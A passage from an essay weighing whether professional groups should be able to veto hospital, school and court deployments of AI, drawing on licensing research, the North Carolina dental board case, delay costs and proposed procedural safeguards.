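The third argument is that managers have budgets to meet and vendors have products to sell, so someone else should be able to block a deployment. Axon announced its plan for armed drones a few weeks after its ethics board voted against a much smaller plan. Sahoo and colleagues give several reasons why advice fails under such pressure: people who share responsibility can each leave it to the others, an institution that holds back alone loses money to its rivals, and a record that somebody considered the risks can replace acting on them.

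Sahoo and colleagues illustrate the first of these reasons with a formula. If *n* people share responsibility equally, and α is the probability that each additional person coordinates with the rest, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is α^(n−1)/n. With six people and α at 0.95, it is about 13%. They then assume that the share is 100% wherever a veto exists. The NHS's record suggests that this is far too optimistic, since most systems in the English survey lacked the safety reports that the rules require.

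A veto at one hospital does little to relieve competitive pressure, because a nearby hospital can still buy the system and advertise it. The staff who hold the veto also depend on the same budget as the managers. They can resist pressure only if their employer can't punish them for blocking a deployment.

The fourth argument, public trust, is the weakest. In Gallup's December 2024 poll, about three in four Americans rated nurses' honesty and ethics as high or very high. About half said the same of doctors, and fewer than one in five of lawyers. If public trust were the basis for approval, nurses would have a better claim than doctors to approve hospital AI, and lawyers would have hardly any claim to approve AI in the courts. Trust in a nurse's honesty also doesn't show how well she can read a validation report. A hospital may even seek her approval to reassure patients, whether or not she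 had time to check the system.

### Protecting patients or protecting work

The law professor Frank Pasquale, in *The New Laws of Robotics*, gives a different reason for protecting the professions. His first rule is that AI should complement professionals, not replace them. He argues that meaningful work matters to people's self-worth and to how communities govern themselves, so machines should take over dangerous or degrading jobs and support people in fulfilling ones. He is comfortable with robots that cut meat but hesitates over robots that look after small children. He addresses the rule to the people who build the machines and doesn't propose that professions approve what they build. In the Futures Podcast episode *New Laws of Robotics w/ Frank Pasquale*, he said he knew the rule would be controversial, partly because many people want the professions automated.

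Pasquale says openly that he wants to protect work. A panel with a veto might want the same thing but say it was protecting patients. The sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in 1988 that professions develop by competing with one another for control of particular kinds of work, which he called jurisdiction. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026), which applies his idea to journalists, describes jurisdiction as the authority to set a task's standards, perform it and judge the results. A technology that lets people hand the task to someone or something else threatens that authority, and professions respond by defending their boundaries. A veto over AI would let them do this by keeping the technology out.

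Dentists in North Carolina did something similar. They began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and by 2003 people without dental licences were offering the service for less. Dentists complained to the state's dental board, mostly about low prices and seldom about possible harm. Six of the board's eight members had to be practising dentists, elected by other dentists. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering whitening businesses and manufacturers to stop, and many of the letters warned that unlicensed dentistry was a crime. It also advised shopping malls to consider expelling whitening kiosks. State law did not define whitening as dentistry, but the businesses stopped offering it.

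The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, brought a case against the board and cited evidence that the procedure was safe. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC*. The Court held that a board controlled by active members of the trade it regulates is immune from competition law only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must examine the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not belong to the trade. The majority thought ethical standards and private motives can blend in ways that the members themselves find hard to notice, and it did not accuse the dentists of bad faith.

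Justice Samuel Alito dissented. He thought it reasonable for states to let practitioners regulate a technical profession, because a dental board of accountants would be less self-serving but would know little about dentistry. He also asked what counted as control of a board, and whether a minority that could obstruct the other members would have it. His question matters for AI because a veto lets a minority obstruct the others.

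A state medical board that vetoed an AI prescribing service would be excluding a competitor of its own members. To be safe from a competition case, it would need a state official who could overrule it, so its veto would not be final. This risk is much smaller for a hospital committee, which chooses tools for one hospital and doesn't shut anyone out of the market. Professionals also have a stronger financial motive to block some systems than others. Nurses have little to lose from an accurate sepsis alert, because a nurse still has to respond to it, whereas Nolla's acne app replaces a visit that a dermatologist would charge for.

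### What licensing has done for quality and prices

Occupational licensing, which economists have studied for decades, resembles a veto in that practitioners often help decide who may compete with them. *How Does Occupational Licensing Affect U.S. Consumers and Workers?*, a review of this research, reports no definitive link between licensing and better service, but several studies found that licences raise workers' pay and consumers' prices. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) analysed transactions on a large online platform for home improvement. It found less competition and higher prices in states with stricter licensing rules, but customers there gave no better reviews and were no more likely to use the platform again. Stanford News' *The value of occupational licensing dims in the online world* cautions that the results may not apply to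 other professions, such as health workers. Most people can judge a plumber's repair more easily than a doctor's diagnosis.

The Institute for Justice campaigns against licensing rules. Its *Appendix C* lists one study that found that regulation had no effect on dental health and another that found that teacher certification had no effect on pupils' test scores. But its *Steep Consumer and Economic Costs With Limited Benefits* acknowledges evidence that licensing midwives in the early twentieth century reduced deaths among mothers and babies, and its *Prior Research Findings* describes the research as mixed. Midwife licensing may be the best comparison for AI in medicine if buyers can't tell good systems from bad ones and bad ones can kill. The home improvement data are more relevant to a tool whose faults its users would soon notice.

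Nurse practitioners provide a closer comparison, because they are a cheaper alternative to doctors. They are nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and prescribe, and American states differ on whether a doctor must supervise them. Chan and Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, compared them with doctors in emergency departments run by the American veterans' health service, where chance partly determined who saw whom. On average, the nurse practitioners used more resources and their patients did worse. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors and so has an interest in the result, reports in *Nurse practitioners' care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED* that stays in the study were 11% longer and preventable hospital admissions within 30 days were 20% higher.

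These results support the doctors' claim that training matters. But Chan and Chen found larger differences within each profession than between the two, so many nurse practitioners did better than many doctors. A rule that kept all nurse practitioners out would exclude some of the better clinicians and admit some of the worse ones. This is a reason to test each AI system's results rather than refuse the whole category.

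*Variation in Patient Outcomes Across Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice Levels* (Li, Tahashilder and colleagues, 2025) compared older Americans' hospital results in 2019 under different state rules. In states where nurse practitioners had full authority without a transition period, patients' odds of dying in hospital were 11% higher than in the most restrictive states. In states that required a transition period, the odds were about the same as in the most restrictive states. Patients in both groups of full-authority states were less likely to return to hospital within 30 days. States differ in many other ways, and one year's data can't separate those differences from the effect of the rules. Still, the pattern fits Utah's phased introduction of its prescription systems.

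### The cost of waiting

A slow veto harms the patients, pupils and litigants who go without a useful system, and they rarely appear before the panel. In July 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported on nearly 40,000 visits. Some clinicians had an AI program that checked their decisions as they worked and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the program. OpenAI made the underlying model, and patients' own reports of recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups. But clinics like these have few specialists to consult, so if the program reduces errors as much as the reviewers found, delaying it by a year would have led to many avoidable mistakes.

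American certificate-of-need laws show how requiring approval can limit care in places already short of it. Under these laws, hospitals and other providers need a regulator's permission to open or expand. *Rural Healthcare Access and Supply Constraints* (2024) found that repealing the rule for hospitals led to substantially more hospitals in both rural and urban areas, although supporters say the laws protect rural services. *The Causal Effect of Repealing Certificate-of-Need Laws for Ambulatory Surgical Centers* (2024) cites a literature review by Mitchell that associated the laws with less access, higher costs and lower quality. However, these regulators decide whether an area needs another hospital, whereas a review of AI would decide whether a system works. The studies therefore show the harm of requiring permission without the safety benefit that a good review might bring.

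Removing a professional restriction doesn't always improve access either. Fitzpatrick, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Variations in Nurse Practitioner full practice authority in the United States*, studied three states that had let nurse practitioners work without a doctor's oversight. Primary care visits to nurse practitioners rose slightly, but the rise was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between counties. They write in their summary that the change boosts access and patient outcomes, which is more than these results support.

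A rough calculation with invented numbers can show when a review is worth the wait. Suppose hospitals consider 100 systems, 80 of them safe, and that each safe system helps four patients a month while each unsafe one harms four. A panel of three that decides by majority approves 78 of the safe systems and 4 of the unsafe ones, roughly as in the earlier example with independent mistakes. The table counts patients over one year. The last column repeats the calculation with each unsafe system harming ten patients a month instead of four.

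| Arrangement | Helped | Harmed | Helped minus harmed | Helped minus harmed, with worse faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No approval needed | 3,840 | 960 | 2,880 | 1,440 |
| Panel decides in six weeks | 3,276 | 168 | 3,108 | 2,856 |
| Panel decides in three months | 2,808 | 144 | 2,664 | 2,448 |
| No approval needed, but staff stop unsafe systems after one month | 3,840 | 80 | 3,760 | 3,640 |

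A six-week review does better than none. A three-month review does worse than none when faults are mild and much better when they are serious, so a hospital has good reason to move quickly on a scheduling tool and slowly on one that chooses drug doses. (The sum treats one patient harmed as cancelling out one patient helped, and many people would give the harm more weight.)

The bottom row's advantage depends on staff noticing the fault within a month. Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's sepsis model for years before outside researchers showed how many cases it missed. Suspending a system also can't make up for a year of mathematics that pupils didn't learn. A power to suspend can replace prior approval only where harm shows quickly and the institution can undo it.

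Blocking a deployment may also leave people with something worse. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) notes that lay users and AI agents increasingly act in professional domains, including legal and medical advice. If a hospital rejects a symptom checker, a patient can still ask a chatbot at home, which the hospital's nurses have never tested and can't switch off.

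### The people the profession serves

When doctors or teachers block an AI program, their patients or students live with the result. For example, a defendant who speaks little English might wait in jail until a human interpreter is free. Interpreters could be right that a translation program makes more mistakes than they do. The defendant might still prefer the program, or he might prefer to wait, but a veto by interpreters would make that choice for him.

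Collins and Evans distinguish rights based on expertise from those of people with a stake in the result. Experts can establish that a program misses more cases among older patients. Whether a shorter queue makes up for this depends on what people value, and older patients have at least as strong a claim to a say in that as radiologists do. Cardiff University's *Three Dimensions of Expertise*, a page about Collins and Evans's later work, describes the final choice as "always a political decision".

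Sahoo and colleagues would give communities threatened by a military system binding votes equal to those of technical experts, and would let their objections block a project. This is harder to arrange in a hospital. Patients who come in for an hour don't form a community that can elect representatives, and they disagree with one another. One friendly patient picked by the hospital would not represent the rest, just as one friendly radiologist would not represent other radiologists.

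Still, patients' representatives can learn enough to take part. Collins and Evans cite American AIDS activists who learned the language of clinical trials so they could argue with researchers. Lawyers and doctors also owe duties to particular clients and patients, which vendors don't, so a professional veto gives some protection to people who can't take part in the decision. This argument is stronger for safety, where professionals and the people they serve usually want the same thing, than for trade-offs between safety, speed and cost.

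### When the AI does the task better

In June 2025 Microsoft reported that a diagnostic system built on an OpenAI model solved about 80% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Experienced general doctors averaged about 20% on the same kind of case. The doctors could not look anything up or ask a colleague, and the journal chooses cases that are unusual. But models have improved since then, and a hospital can no longer assume that its doctors are better at diagnosis than the system they are reviewing.

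Not all the comparisons that companies cite show this. Reason cites a study in which Doctronic's AI matched the clinician's diagnosis with its first diagnosis in 81% of cases and agreed on the treatment plan in 99.2%. These figures don't show who was right when the two differed, so the study isn't evidence that the AI is better or worse than a doctor. Results outside medicine are weaker still. In the Wisconsin bail study, a large language model did worse than the judges, though newer models might do better.

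If an AI reads scans better than any radiologist on the panel, a radiologist's personal opinion of its readings is a poor reason to block it. Radiologists can still judge whether the hospital should use the AI without outperforming it, by comparing its readings with what surgeons and biopsies later found, though a statistician could do this too. Their own knowledge is also useful for matters the accuracy figures don't cover, such as whether the hospital has enough staff to act on a result at night.

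Education and justice often have no equivalent of a biopsy, which can show whether a diagnosis was right. An essay's correct mark is whatever qualified examiners agree on after careful reading. An AI that is said to mark better than teachers therefore usually just agrees with the examiners more consistently than a single teacher does, and teachers as a group still set the standard. In court, better predictions would not have answered Loomis's complaint that the formula was secret. Gains in AI ability therefore weaken the case for a veto most in diagnosis and least in grading and sentencing.

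A professional veto could also become less effective over time. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) argues that AI may disrupt how professions renew their expertise. A radiologist who has never read scans without help would be less able to notice that a program had learned to recognise chest tubes rather than disease. The paper hypothesises that groups such as professional associations could protect a profession's shared knowledge through monitoring, peer sanctions and rules that members help to make. If the paper is right, a hospital that wants competent reviewers in ten years has to keep giving junior doctors some unaided work now.

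### Safeguards that would make a veto easier to defend

American administrative law deals with a similar problem, because government agencies may pursue their own aims and know more about their subjects than the legislatures and courts that oversee them. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws lessons from this law for handing governance decisions to AI, and most of them apply just as well to a professional panel. The legislature gives an agency a limited task and a principle to follow. The agency must let the public comment on new rules, consider the whole record and give its true reasons when it decides. A judge who can't assess the science can still check whether the agency did these things.

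Suppose a hospital lets its radiologists veto imaging software. The table shows what each safeguard would do for people who object to the veto.

| Safeguard | Objection it answers | What it leaves standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members declare their interests, and anyone who would gain or lose from a decision stands aside | Self-interest, for individuals | The whole specialty may share the interest |
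| The panel publishes its criteria before it sees a product | Self-interest, since members can't invent a new test for a rival | Members may write strict criteria to begin with |
| A deadline that depends on how serious a fault could be | Cost of delay | A hurried panel may approve more unsafe systems or reject more safe ones |
| Written reasons, with the evidence | Self-interest and mandate, because outsiders can challenge the decision | Skilled writers can justify a refusal they wanted anyway |
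| Appeal to someone outside the specialty | Self-interest and wrongful refusals | The appeal takes time, and the person who hears it may share the managers' priorities |
| Approval that expires after a year or a major update | Relevance, because the panel must look at newer results | More work for reviewers who already have too little time |
| Power to suspend a system in use | Cost of delay, since the panel can approve sooner | Slow or hidden harm |
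| Voting seats for patients, pupils or former defendants | Mandate | Who chooses them, and whom they speak for |

Conflict-of-interest rules work least well in cases like that of the North Carolina dentists. Eight of the ten people who served on the board in those years whitened teeth for a fee, so asking the interested members to stand aside would have left almost nobody to decide. A hospital could use radiologists from another region, whose jobs don't depend on the program, though they would know less about the hospital's wards. Published criteria help more, especially if they include a result that a system has to achieve on local patients. A refusal based on a missed target is easier to check than one based on clinical judgment. Using a target also partly addresses the relevance objection, since the panel's opinion of the AI matters less than the AI's results.

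A deadline needs a rule for what happens when the panel misses it. If silence means approval, an overworked panel will approve systems it had no time to review, and England's safety officers would approve many this way. If silence means refusal, the panel can block a system by doing nothing. The hospital could instead require a named executive to approve or refuse the system in writing, or it could allow a silent trial, which wouldn't help patients immediately but would produce the local evidence the panel needs.

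Caputo's account of administrative law suggests that an outsider hearing an appeal can check the panel's procedure and reasons without redoing its work. That may be enough inside a single hospital, where the radiologists' veto would stand unless they had ignored the evidence or broken their own rules. It would not protect a state licensing board, because the Supreme Court requires the state's supervisor to review the substance of a board's decision and to be able to change it. The board would in effect be advising that official. A legislature could give the veto itself to a state body that practising members of the profession don't control, but no one could say how many seats those members may hold until Alito's question about obstructive minorities is answered.
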